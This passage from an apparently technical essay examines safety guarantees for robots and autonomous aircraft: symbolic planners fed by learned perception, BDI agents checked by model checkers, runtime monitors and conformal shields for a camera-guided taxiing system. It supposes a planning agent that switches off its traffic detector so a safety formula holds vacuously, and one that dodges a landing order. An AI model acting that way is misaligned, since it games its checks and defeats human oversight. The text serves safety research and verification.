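  preconditions:  inside(x, microwave), closed(microwave), ceramic(x)
  adds:           hot(x)
```

The drink is in a steel cup with a white enamel coating. The network has seen thousands of white ceramic mugs and reports `ceramic(cup)`. The planner finds a plan that meets every precondition:

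| Action | What the planner records | What happens in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | The microwave is open | The microwave is open |
| Put the cup in | A ceramic cup is inside | A steel cup is inside |
| Close the microwave | The microwave is closed | The microwave is closed |
| Heat the cup | The cup is hot | The cup sparks and damages the microwave |

The designer remembered to exclude metal, and the planner followed the rule. A program that checked the plan against the action descriptions would approve it. Albinhassan and colleagues state the same limit for their own agent. Its plans are always executable under the symbolic rules, but they are guaranteed to be executable in the simulator only if the rules are sound and each name refers to the right object.

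More looking may not help. A second look helped the doorway robot because the errors in its two looks were independent, but enamel hides the steel from every angle. Picking up the cup would confirm its location but not its material. The robot needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether a magnet sticks to the cup.

Planning again after each action would not help either. *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2025) recommends that a robot observe the result of each action and make a new plan if something has gone wrong. This works when a door turns out to be locked, but in the kitchen the first sign of the error is the spark. The household agent would not notice even a locked door in time to change its plan, because it carries out the whole plan without looking again.

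The risk also grows with the number of labels a plan relies on. If there are ten, each with an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 74 per cent. Albinhassan and colleagues keep the number down by collecting only the facts that the goal requires. Engineers can use statistical bounds on perception error to estimate how often labels will be wrong, but not to predict which ones.

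The symbolic design does make the mistake easy to find afterwards, because an engineer can read `ceramic(cup)` in the planner's list and compare it with the cup.

### The case for separating perception from planning

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, roboticists at MIT, want robots to learn much of their perception and physical skill but to choose actions by explicit planning. They define the engineer's task as finding the policy π, a rule that turns the robot's whole history into its next action, that maximises

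Σ P(w) × V(π, w)

where the sum runs over every world w the robot might encounter, P(w) is the probability of that world, and V(π, w) is the value of using the policy there. One could train a single network to be this policy. But it would need an answer ready for every combination of objects, goals and histories, and learning them all would take an enormous amount of experience.

A world model is often simpler than the policy derived from it. A robot that knows the mugs are in the left-hand cupboard can use that fact to make tea, set the table and tidy up, and has to learn it only once. If someone moves the mugs, the robot can change one entry and plan again, whereas a trained policy might need different actions in thousands of situations. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez add that such a model is easier for people to interpret.

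Some people think that separating perception from planning could make these agents safer. Engineers already know how to write planning algorithms, but they lack perception as good as a person's. They could train a perception system by any method that works, discard whatever part of it had learned to choose actions, and connect the rest to a readable planner. Before the robot moved, they could run its plan through the world model and examine the predicted outcome. The remaining problem would be to make the learned representation intelligible, so that the network's symbol `ceramic` meant what people mean by the word. This may be easier than training a network to choose well in every situation.

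The household agent supports this argument on a small scale. Its facts concern a few objects and containers, and anyone can check `inside(apple, fridge)` by opening the fridge. An agent that did a wide range of human work might need millions of learned concepts, most of them without names, and would keep changing them as it learned. If it revised its plan five times a second, it would make 432,000 revisions a day. People could not inspect that many, and an automatic inspector would also need to interpret the concepts correctly.

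### What a planner leaves out

A more basic objection is that hand-written planning languages are too limited to describe the real world. Standard PDDL, in which facts are true or false and each action's result is certain, can handle putting a glass in a dishwasher but falls far short of expressing a rule such as "do not harm anyone", because no one can list the facts that would amount to harm in every situation. Even grasping an object depends on its shape, weight, surface and surroundings. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez accept that people cannot write all this down, and they would use learned modules for much of it. For example, a module might judge whether a plate is level enough to keep a sandwich from sliding off. The planner can then use a readable condition, `level(plate)`, but the module determines what the condition means.

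Search also takes a lot of computation. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are 10<sup>30</sup> sequences of 30 actions, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 30 trillion years. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez call optimal planning for a complex robot over hours or days completely intractable. They would plan in broad steps first, consider only likely outcomes, and correct the plan along the way. These shortcuts make planning possible, but the robot may miss the best plan or overlook an unlikely accident. Given unlimited time, the household agent's search would almost certainly find a plan if one existed, but the researchers gave it 250 seconds per task.

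The objection most relevant to safety is that the networks end up making the important choices. In the kitchen, the network made the important decision when it chose between `ceramic` and `steel`, and the rest was routine. Networks can also shape the utility function. In Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's design, the robot's objectives come partly from a module that infers what its users want from their words and behaviour. If the inference is wrong, the planner will competently pursue the wrong objective, as ME did when its designers changed its rewards.

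They also suggest using fast learned policies in familiar situations and the planner in unfamiliar ones. This saves time, but for much of the day the robot would act without a readable plan, and another learned component would decide whether a situation was familiar. An engineer who relied on the planner to enforce a safety rule would have to make sure the fast policies obeyed it too.

The planner is still useful because it prevents impossible actions and records the assumptions behind each plan. When a neural network writes the plan, logic that checks it can provide some of the same protection. Neither the planner nor the checking logic can determine whether an object is steel or ceramic.

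### World models inside general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an approximate model of its environment, even if nobody gave it one. Having a world model therefore sets explicit planners apart less than their proponents assume.

The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent always knows the true state. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. The proof allows for an imperfect agent with failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

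To extract the model, an observer offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The observer asks it to push the door ten times and achieve either "at most r openings" or "more than r openings". Each option requires a different first action, so the robot's first move shows which it is pursuing.

With r set to 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 0.35, so a perfect agent goes for more than six. With r set to 7, the chance of at most seven openings is about 0.62, so the agent switches to at most seven. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time, without seeing the door. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can build a model of the whole environment.

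Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate P̂ for a transition with true probability P is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the sticky door and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, this gives about 0.23 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 100. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

The bound is weaker for rare events. If an action causes an accident 1 per cent of the time, the permitted error at depth 100 is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the risk, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still act as if the accident never happens. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn these improbable transitions, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

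Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and their error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action is an exception and need not contain a model.

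*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. The proof for partly random agents in a fully observed environment requires the agent's failure rate to be below one half. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

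The theorem implies that a general agent trained end to end must still learn how the world behaves. This gives designers some hope of inspecting agents that have no written model. But the theorem proves only that the policy contains this information. The agent may not use it to plan, and the theorem does not show how the network stores it.

It also does not make the network's own concepts intelligible, because the observer's questions are about states and actions that the observer has already named. For example, to learn what the agent would expect of an enamelled steel cup, someone must first have thought to distinguish it from a ceramic one. The agent in the original theorem also always knows the true state, so it could never mistake one cup for the other.

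The theorem implies little about self-models. The extracted probabilities describe the effects of the agent's actions, including changes in its battery charge if the states include that charge. They need not describe the agent's goals or predict what it will choose to do next.

An explicit model is also easier to correct. If an engineer finds that `heat` has no condition about metal, they can add one, which changes the next plan. Correcting a model extracted from a network changes only the copy, so the engineer would still have to retrain the agent.

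## A pilot program whose decisions can be model-checked

If people can read an agent's rules, they can also check them with a computer. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists who did much of this work at the University of Liverpool, design autonomous systems so that they can be checked this way. In *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2020), they put one symbolic agent in charge of all the other components, so in an unmanned aircraft it does the pilot's job. Neural networks may recognise objects, and control software may move the flaps or the wheels, but the agent makes every high-level decision.

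The design includes a self-model and has room for learned perception. It has no utility function, and the agent chooses among plans that programmers wrote in advance instead of searching for new ones.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

The program in charge is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing.

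Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, write such agents in a language called Gwendolen. Each plan has a trigger, which is usually a new belief or goal, a guard, which lists conditions on the agent's beliefs, and a body, which lists what to do. In simplified notation, a plan for avoiding another aircraft might look like this:

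```
avoid_traffic
  trigger:  new belief detected(aircraft)
  guard:    believes airborne,  does not believe avoiding
  body:     add belief avoiding,  turn(right)
```

In each cycle, the agent takes in new information, updates its beliefs, and picks a new belief or goal to deal with. It looks for plans whose trigger matches and whose guard holds, and adopts one of them as an intention. It then carries out the next step of an intention and reads its sensors again. If the aircraft is surveying a field when the detector reports traffic, the new belief triggers `avoid_traffic`, and the agent sends the control system a request to turn right. The control system calculates how far to move each control surface.

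Guards test statements that are true or false, so in the satellites that Dennis and colleagues built, a separate program converts sensor measurements into such statements. For example, it turns a drop in fuel pressure into the belief `broken(x)`, meaning that the thruster on the x axis has failed.

A person can read the agent's list of intentions to see what it is trying to do. The trigger and guard of the chosen plan show why the agent chose it, and a log of past actions shows how well the agent's parts are working. Dennis and colleagues point out that such records would help accident investigators find out what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve. However, the records explain only the symbolic program's decisions. They can show that the agent turned because it believed there was an aircraft ahead, but not why a neural network mistook a cloud for one.

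### Noticing that a part has failed

A capability is something the agent can do, stored with its preconditions and effects. Suppose an aircraft has a capability `lower_wheels`, which requires a low enough airspeed and should result in `wheels_down` within 15 seconds. After using it, the agent checks whether its new beliefs include `wheels_down` and records a failure if they don't. After repeated failures, it can stop using `lower_wheels` and look for another capability with the same effect, such as releasing a catch so that the wheels drop under their own weight. Stringer and colleagues' agent would also try to learn a corrected description of the failing action.

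The satellites are a simple example of this. Each has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If the pressure in one line drops, the agent switches to the other and continues towards its position. Autonomy matters because a satellite in low orbit is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass.

The agent also needs to decide how many failed checks are enough to conclude that something has gone wrong. Suppose an aircraft's wheels fail to lower on one flight in 1,000, and the sensor that confirms they are down misses them one time in 20. After one missing confirmation, the chance that the wheels have failed is about 2 per cent. After three in a row, it is about 89 per cent, provided the sensor's errors are independent. If the sensor has a broken wire, repeating the check does not help. As with the enamelled cup, the agent then needs a different kind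 of evidence, such as the extra drag that lowered wheels cause.

### Checking a rule of the air

Dennis and Fisher's main example is an agent with 36 plans that flies an unmanned aircraft. The rules of the air require pilots to avoid collisions, and the researchers express this requirement as a formula:

□(B detected(aircraft) → ◇ B engaging(emergency_avoidance))

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "at some point from now on", and B means "the agent believes". In words, whenever the agent believes an aircraft is detected, it eventually believes it is engaging emergency avoidance.

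AJPF, the model checker for these agents, runs the program itself, whereas model checkers often examine a simplified model of it. It supplies one possible set of perceptions, follows the agent's response, then backs up and tries another, until it has covered every case. This is slower than checking a model, but the result applies to the actual code. If a guard restricted `avoid_traffic` to level flight, and no other plan covered a climb, AJPF would find a run in which the agent detected traffic while climbing and did nothing.

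The formula describes the agent's beliefs and choices, so it can be true while the aircraft is heading for a collision:

| What happens | Is the formula true? |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the other aircraft, so the agent never believes there is one | Yes |
| The agent begins the manoeuvre, but a jammed rudder keeps the aircraft on course | Yes |
| The agent believes there is an aircraft and continues its survey | No |

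Suppose the detector sees 95 per cent of approaching aircraft and the manoeuvre works 99 per cent of the time. Even with a flawless agent, the system would fail in about 6 encounters out of 100. Bounds on camera error could help engineers estimate the first figure, but model checking does not help estimate either figure. The formula also sets no deadline, so an agent that started to turn ten minutes later would satisfy it.

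Dennis and colleagues choose this kind of property because, they argue, nobody can exhaustively verify an autonomous system together with the real world. They consider it crucial to establish that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They therefore replace □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, which they read as saying that the agent never believes something bad happens. The formula is stronger than that reading, because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no belief either way would satisfy the reading but not the formula, so an engineer has to be clear about which one the checker has proved.

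### From beliefs to the world

Engineers can extend such a result to the real world by adding assumptions about it. Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person trapped in rubble. The robot may leave once it believes that it has found the person or that every square is empty. The checker confirmed that the robot never believes it can leave otherwise. But a robot with a faulty sensor could satisfy this property and still leave the person behind.

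The checker also confirmed that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. From this result and three assumptions, an automatic theorem prover derived that the robot eventually finds the person. The assumptions are that the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square, that its beliefs about its own position are correct, and that the person does not move. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other.

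The assumption about position concerns the accuracy of the robot's self-model. If the wheels slip and the robot records a move it did not make, it may mark a square as searched without having entered it.

Engineers can instead model the decisions and the physics together as a hybrid automaton, a set of discrete states in which quantities such as speed change continuously. This covers more of the system, but Dennis and colleagues report that the method scales badly as the agent's reasoning becomes more complex. Engineers also usually have to reanalyse the whole system after a change. The researchers prefer to check the decisions separately and combine the result with a separate analysis of the control system. One of their examples does this for a car that must keep a safe distance and change lanes only when it is safe.

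### Too many possibilities

The checker has to try every combination of perceptions for its result to hold whatever the agent perceives. Ten yes-or-no perceptions have 1,024 combinations, so three rounds of them give more than a billion sequences. Many sequences lead to the same state, which the checker has to examine only once. But the number of distinct states can still grow very fast, which is known as the state-explosion problem.

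The satellites give an idea of its size. Dennis and colleagues ran these checks on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| What the checker examined | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite whose thrusters never fail | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite whose x thruster may fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of whose three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A lead agent directing four satellites into a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
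| A lead agent changing the formation from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The rows concern different properties, so the number of things that can go wrong is not the only reason their results differ. Checking time depends on both the number of states and how much reasoning the program does between them. The checker needed about 0.15 seconds per state for the satellite with one unreliable thruster and about 1.2 seconds per state for the change of formation.

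Even these small checks found cases that testing had missed. The team had already run the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures, and on physical satellites in a laboratory, which they pushed off course by hand. In the missed cases, information changed unusually fast. For example, the agent might learn of a newly broken thruster after it had already abandoned the manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster might break again. The researchers added plans for these cases.

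They also restricted what the checker tried, to keep the number of states manageable. They let perceptions change only when the agent took an action, as if reasoning took no time. They checked each agent separately and then combined the results by logic, which required assumptions about the messages between agents. The checks on satellite teams left out thruster failures, corrupted messages and malicious agents.

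The result for the satellite with one unreliable thruster shows how much a guarantee can depend on such conditions. The checker proved that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position in the middle of a line, if all of the following are true:

- Whenever the agent requests a route to that position, it eventually believes it has one.
- Whenever it follows the route, it eventually believes it has arrived.
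- Whenever it switches fuel lines, it eventually believes the thruster works again.
- A thruster fault never forces it to give up.
- The other two thrusters never fail.

The second condition assumes that following the route leads the agent to believe it has arrived, which is much of what one would like to know. The proof establishes that the agent makes the right requests in the right circumstances and does not get stuck between them. Dennis and colleagues also wanted to include the conditions for the other two thrusters in the formula, but this made the problem too large to handle in a reasonable time.

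### When an assumption is false

Dennis and Fisher use cruise control to show what happens when an assumption fails. Their example agent controls a car's speed using four yes-or-no perceptions: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is pressing the accelerator, and whether the driver is pressing the brake. If the engineers assume that nobody presses both pedals at once, that leaves only 12 of the 16 possible combinations to check.

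If a driver in thick boots then presses the accelerator and brake together, the agent faces a situation that the checker never examined. It may still behave well, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect that. One plan might respond to the accelerator by speeding up while another responds to the brake by slowing down, and nobody has checked which plan would take effect.

Dennis and Fisher address this with a runtime monitor, a program that compares what the agent perceives with the proof's assumptions while the system runs. When both pedals go down, the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. The car can then switch to a simpler program, such as one that always obeys the brake. This fallback needs its own verification, without the assumption that failed.

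A monitor can detect a violated assumption only if the violation shows up in the information it receives. It can easily detect two pedals pressed at once. But if its only information about distance comes from the distance sensor, it cannot detect a reading that is plausible but wrong. A warning may also come too late. If an assumption fails a tenth of a second before a collision, the monitor can do little more than record the failure.

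The monitor is still useful because it lets engineers make strong assumptions without relying on them blindly. If it reports violations of an assumption every week, that assumption is wrong, and they can remove it and rerun the checker.

### From written plans to utilities

An agent can also rank bad outcomes without using numbers. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes a Gwendolen agent that drives a simulated taxi on a small grid. The obstacles never move, and each would cause low, moderate or high damage if hit. When a collision is unavoidable, the agent has to choose a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise a moderate-damage one.

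The researchers checked this rule with the taxi next to three obstacles and one passenger to collect. The check covered 25,465 states, and the longest search path was 444 steps. The rule does not restrict the agent when every obstacle would cause high damage.

"Damage" here means damage to the vehicle. The obstacles in the simulation are marked squares, but on a real street a concrete wall would damage a car far more than a cyclist would. An agent that followed the rule correctly would hit the cyclist rather than the wall, and the proof would still be valid. As with Russell and colleagues' robot vacuum cleaner, proving that an agent meets a requirement does not show that the requirement is a good one.

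A utility maximiser would replace this short ranking with numbers, which makes the rule of the air harder to guarantee. Suppose that continuing on course is worth 10 if the other aircraft passes safely and −10,000 if the two collide. Turning away is worth 4, because it costs time and fuel. If p is the agent's estimate of the chance of a collision, then

EU(continue) = 10 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p = 10 − 10,010p

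This is greater than 4 whenever p is below about 0.0006, so an agent that detects an aircraft and estimates the risk at 1 in 2,000 will continue. The formula that held for the 36-plan agent is therefore false for this one.

Engineers can still prove something about such an agent. If they can show that its estimate of p is never below 0.001 once it believes an aircraft is there, then continuing is worth at most −0.01, and turning away is always better. This algebra covers infinitely many values of p, which a model checker could not try one by one. But the proof depends on the utilities as well as the rule. If turning away became inconvenient enough to be worth −20, the agent would again continue at a risk of 1 in 1,000.

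Generating plans by search creates a further difficulty, because a planner can combine actions in ways that nobody wrote down. The engineers can read all 36 written plans and see that none turns off the detector, but a generated plan might. If false alarms cause long delays, and the agent estimates that other aircraft are rare, it may calculate that it does best with the detector off. It would then never believe that an aircraft was there, so the rule-of-the-air formula would be true throughout the flight.

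The same difference affects whether people can stop the aircraft. If the agent uses written plans, engineers can add a plan that responds to an order to land, and check that whenever the agent believes it has received the order, it eventually believes it is landing. They can also check that no plan interferes with the radio. The agent cannot invent a way around the order, although a broken radio could still block it. With a planner, engineers would also have to show that no combination of actions both avoids the order and has a higher expected utility than obeying it.

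### Norms and self-maintenance

The architecture in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* combines utilities with plans that the agent computes while running. Norms define which actions the agent may, must or must not take, and a value system assigns utilities to outcomes. The planner builds a tree in which the agent's possible actions alternate with its environment's possible responses. It selects a sequence of actions, carries out the first, and updates its information about the world, much as ME does.

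The tree grows exponentially, as in other planners that look far ahead, and the article limits the method to simple systems or short horizons. Computing plans instead of storing them is at least as serious a problem for model checking, because the plans do not exist before the agent starts work. Engineers would have to verify the program that produces the plans, or check each plan before the agent uses it.

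The architecture also extends capability monitoring to a wider range of needs. If a self-driving car's battery falls below 15 per cent, a self-maintenance module lists possible remedies, such as charging at station A or B, or returning to base. It rejects any that are impossible or forbidden, and passes the one with the highest utility to the planner. The same module can respond to an old map or a loss of trust. In one example, a delivery robot with faulty sensors has taken packages to the wrong places, and the other agents in the factory no longer rely on it. The robot might ask for a diagnostic check or offer to make test deliveries.

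The article contrasts this with standard BDI agents, which it describes as mainly reactive and lacking an explicit account of perception. The contrast is weaker for the satellites, because a separate program turns their sensor readings into beliefs and they can switch to a spare fuel line without outside help. But they have no general procedure for comparing remedies, and their programmers had to write a plan for each kind of fault.

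What anyone can prove about the agent depends heavily on how norms interact with utilities. In the article's driving example, running a red light is not an option. Elsewhere, the article says that breaking a norm can bring both gains and sanctions, which the value system weighs against each other. For the unmanned aircraft, a strict norm would remove "continue" from the list of choices as soon as the agent detected traffic. An engineer could then prove, without knowing any of the utilities, that the agent never chooses to continue after detecting traffic.

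If breaking the norm instead carried a penalty of 100, the agent would still turn away in the earlier example, because continuing would be worth at most −90. But if the aircraft were carrying urgent medicine and arriving on time were worth 200 instead of 10, continuing would be worth 100 − 10,200p after the penalty. The agent would then continue if it estimated the risk of a collision at below about 0.9 per cent. For the agent never to break the norm, the penalty would have to exceed any benefit it could expect from doing so.

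The article also proposes comparing an agent's action with the norms and facts in its knowledge base to check whether the agent is knowingly breaking a norm. This resembles Dennis and colleagues' focus on beliefs and has a similar limit, because the agent's beliefs can be wrong. If a neural network classifies a red light as green, the agent will drive through it without knowingly breaking any rule.

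The article calls its architecture a theoretical model and reports no implementation or test. It argues that formal validation is impossible for systems of many such agents, because these systems are too complex and their membership and relationships keep changing. Dennis and colleagues could verify properties of their satellite team partly because the team had a fixed number of members and a short list of possible messages.

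## An aircraft that steers by camera

Dennis and colleagues' proofs start from the agent's beliefs and do not account for the chance that a camera produces a false belief. An experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways has become a common test case for proofs that include the camera. A neural network called TaxiNet uses images of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading, and a conventional controller then steers. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and head within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

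The system uses learned perception but has no utility function, and its controller follows fixed rules instead of searching for plans. Researchers have worked out guarantees for it, but these become harder to keep when a planner steers the aircraft.

### The weakest assumption about the camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, split the system in two. One part, M<sub>1</sub>, is the controller together with a model of how the aircraft moves. The other, M<sub>2</sub>, is the camera and the network. They then use assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves something about a whole system by way of an assumption A that one part makes about the other:

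- M<sub>1</sub> meets the safety requirement P whenever A holds.
- M<sub>2</sub> always satisfies A.
- Therefore M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> together meet P.

The simplest version of their model divides the taxiway into three strips and the possible headings into three ranges. The controller responds to the nine possible readings as follows:

| Reported position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
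|---|---|---|---|
| Left strip | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre strip | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right strip | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The researchers first checked that the aircraft stays safe if every reading is correct. A program then allowed the network to output any reading, found the runs in which the aircraft breaks a limit, and worked backwards to the readings that caused them. Forbidding those readings gives the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of readings guaranteed to keep the aircraft safe and no others.

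The assumption allows the network to make some errors. If the aircraft is in the right strip and heading right, it has to turn left. Three of the nine possible readings produce a left turn, so two incorrect readings are acceptable as well as the correct one. For example, the network may report that the aircraft is in the centre strip, as long as it also reports that the aircraft is heading right. Boeing's engineers use such conditions to help work out what to require of the network.

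The second step of the argument is hard because nobody can feasibly prove that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues turn the assumption into a runtime monitor instead. If the network produces a forbidden reading, the system aborts before the controller acts on it. The monitor for the three-strip model has 7 states, compared with 99 for M<sub>1</sub>. With 101 strips, the monitor has 301 states and takes about 82 seconds to generate.

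This monitor receives only the network's estimates, yet it guarantees safety however bad they are, because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and every command has one certain result. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of strip and heading that the aircraft can reach, so it in effect tracks the aircraft from its turns. An aircraft that followed this model exactly could taxi without its camera, but a real one may drift in a gust of wind, and the monitor would then be tracking the wrong position.

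The aircraft can also stop without violating the guarantee. Using measured error rates, the researchers found that the probability of a forbidden reading approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

Those error rates come from a second method, which estimates how likely the aircraft is to break a limit. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. The result is a confusion matrix. For headings, it gives these rates:

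| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers replaced the camera and network with these probabilities. This makes the whole system a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance of breaking a limit within a given number of steps. A calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the model depends on the number of possible readings, not the size of the network.

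The risk over the first two steps can be calculated by hand. In the three-strip model, an aircraft heading straight in the centre strip has about a 29 per cent chance of turning right, mostly because the network misclassifies its heading as left. The aircraft is then in the right strip and heading right, where only a left turn is safe, and the network's next reading leads to a left turn about 74 per cent of the time. Including the rarer wrong turns to the left, the chance of breaking a limit within two steps is about 8 per cent. The same calculation gives about 1 per cent in a five-strip model, where one wrong turn does not take the aircraft to the outermost strip. The result therefore depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide the taxiway.

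The error rates are also uncertain. TaxiNet never reported "right" for an aircraft heading left, but after 2,101 images the true rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but could not get beyond four steps in two hours of computation. They also had to leave out any error that never appeared in their data.

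They reduced the error rates with a check on the network's internal activity, based on patterns that had accompanied large errors. About 82 per cent of images pass. When one fails, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The share of correct headings is 76 per cent among images that pass, compared with 70 per cent without the check.

### A set of possible positions

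The controller in both methods acts on a single estimate, even when the network's output suggests that another position is nearly as likely. Conformal prediction replaces the single estimate with a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. A standard version works like this:

1. Set aside n labelled images that the network did not see in training. These are the calibration data.
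2. Give each image a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true position.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new image, output every position to which the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, q is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every position with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.55 to the centre strip, 0.35 to the right and 0.10 to the left for an image, the set contains centre and right.

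The guarantee is

P(s ∈ C(o)) ≥ 1 − α

where o is the new image, s is the true position and C(o) is the set. It holds however inaccurate the network is, provided that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new image's score then has an equal chance of landing at any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. A worse network produces larger sets.

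In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) combine these sets with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. They first build a shield for an aircraft that always knows its position. For each position s and action a, a model checker calculates σ(s, a), the chance of breaking a limit within five steps if the aircraft takes that action and then steers as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if σ(s, a) is no greater than a threshold λ.

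The conformal shield permits an action only if it is permitted for every position in the set:

Δ(C) = ⋂<sub>s ∈ C</sub> Δ(s)

Here Δ(s) is the list of actions permitted in position s. In the three-strip model, an aircraft in the centre heading straight may do anything, but one in the right strip heading right may only turn left. If the set contains both of these positions, the aircraft has to turn left. If it also contains "left strip, heading left", from which only a right turn is safe, the aircraft has no permitted action.

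### Safety by standing still

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images and used 15 per cent of them for calibration. The shield generally reduced failures, and at 95 per cent coverage the robot also completed more runs than with a shield that treated the network's single estimate as correct. At higher coverage, the robot often got stuck.

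Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, later compared this shield with two others, using the same network's errors. Both alternatives keep a probability for each position and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and reading. The "single-belief" shield uses the measured error rates, while the "envelope" shield allows each rate to lie anywhere in a confidence interval and prepares for the worst case. The table shows what happened in simulated runs of 20 steps:

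| Shield | Broke a limit | Got stuck | Completed the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Single-belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Envelope | 32% | 46% | 22% |

None of these results would be acceptable on an airfield, and the simulations did not even include a change in conditions. The conformal shield with 99.5 per cent coverage had the fewest failures, mainly because the aircraft hardly moved. Getting stuck is better than leaving the taxiway if the aircraft can stop and call a person. Getting stuck on an active runway is much less safe.

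Scarbro and Mangal suggest that the conformal shield performs poorly because it ignores earlier readings and the relative likelihood of positions. The shield can block an action because of a position that the aircraft could not have reached since the last picture, or one that is barely likely enough to enter the set.

The formal results are weaker than the name "shield" suggests. For an agent that always knows its position and never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the chance of breaking a limit within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)<sup>n</sup>. With λ at 0.1, the strictest value they tested, the bound for 30 steps is 96 per cent. They leave to future work a matching result for an agent that relies on a network.

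### Errors that persist

The 95 per cent coverage applies to each image separately. If errors were independent, the chance that all 20 sets in a run contained the true position would be only about 36 per cent. Engineers can guarantee 95 per cent for the whole run by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among the 20 images, so that each has 99.75 per cent coverage. This works even if the errors are correlated, but it makes the sets larger and the aircraft more likely to get stuck.

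The Markov model assumes that errors are independent, because it draws each one afresh from the aircraft's current position. But as with the broken sensor wire, a persistent cause such as low sun could produce the same mistake in every picture until the aircraft has left the tarmac.

The same assumption affects the check on the network's activity. Each image has a 17.9 per cent chance of failing the check. If the system aborts after ten failures in a row and the failures are independent, it would abort about three times in 100 million attempts. If the cause of the first failure persists for the next nine images, the system could abort almost every time an image fails.

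### A planner that changes what the camera sees

The coverage guarantee is an average over the calibration images, so it can conceal poor performance in unusual places. In the following example, the agent's choices alone reduce coverage from 95 to 80 per cent, though the network, the camera and the weather stay the same:

| | Coverage there | Share of calibration images | Share of images with the planner |
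|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre line | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| Near the edge | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall coverage | | 95% | 80% |

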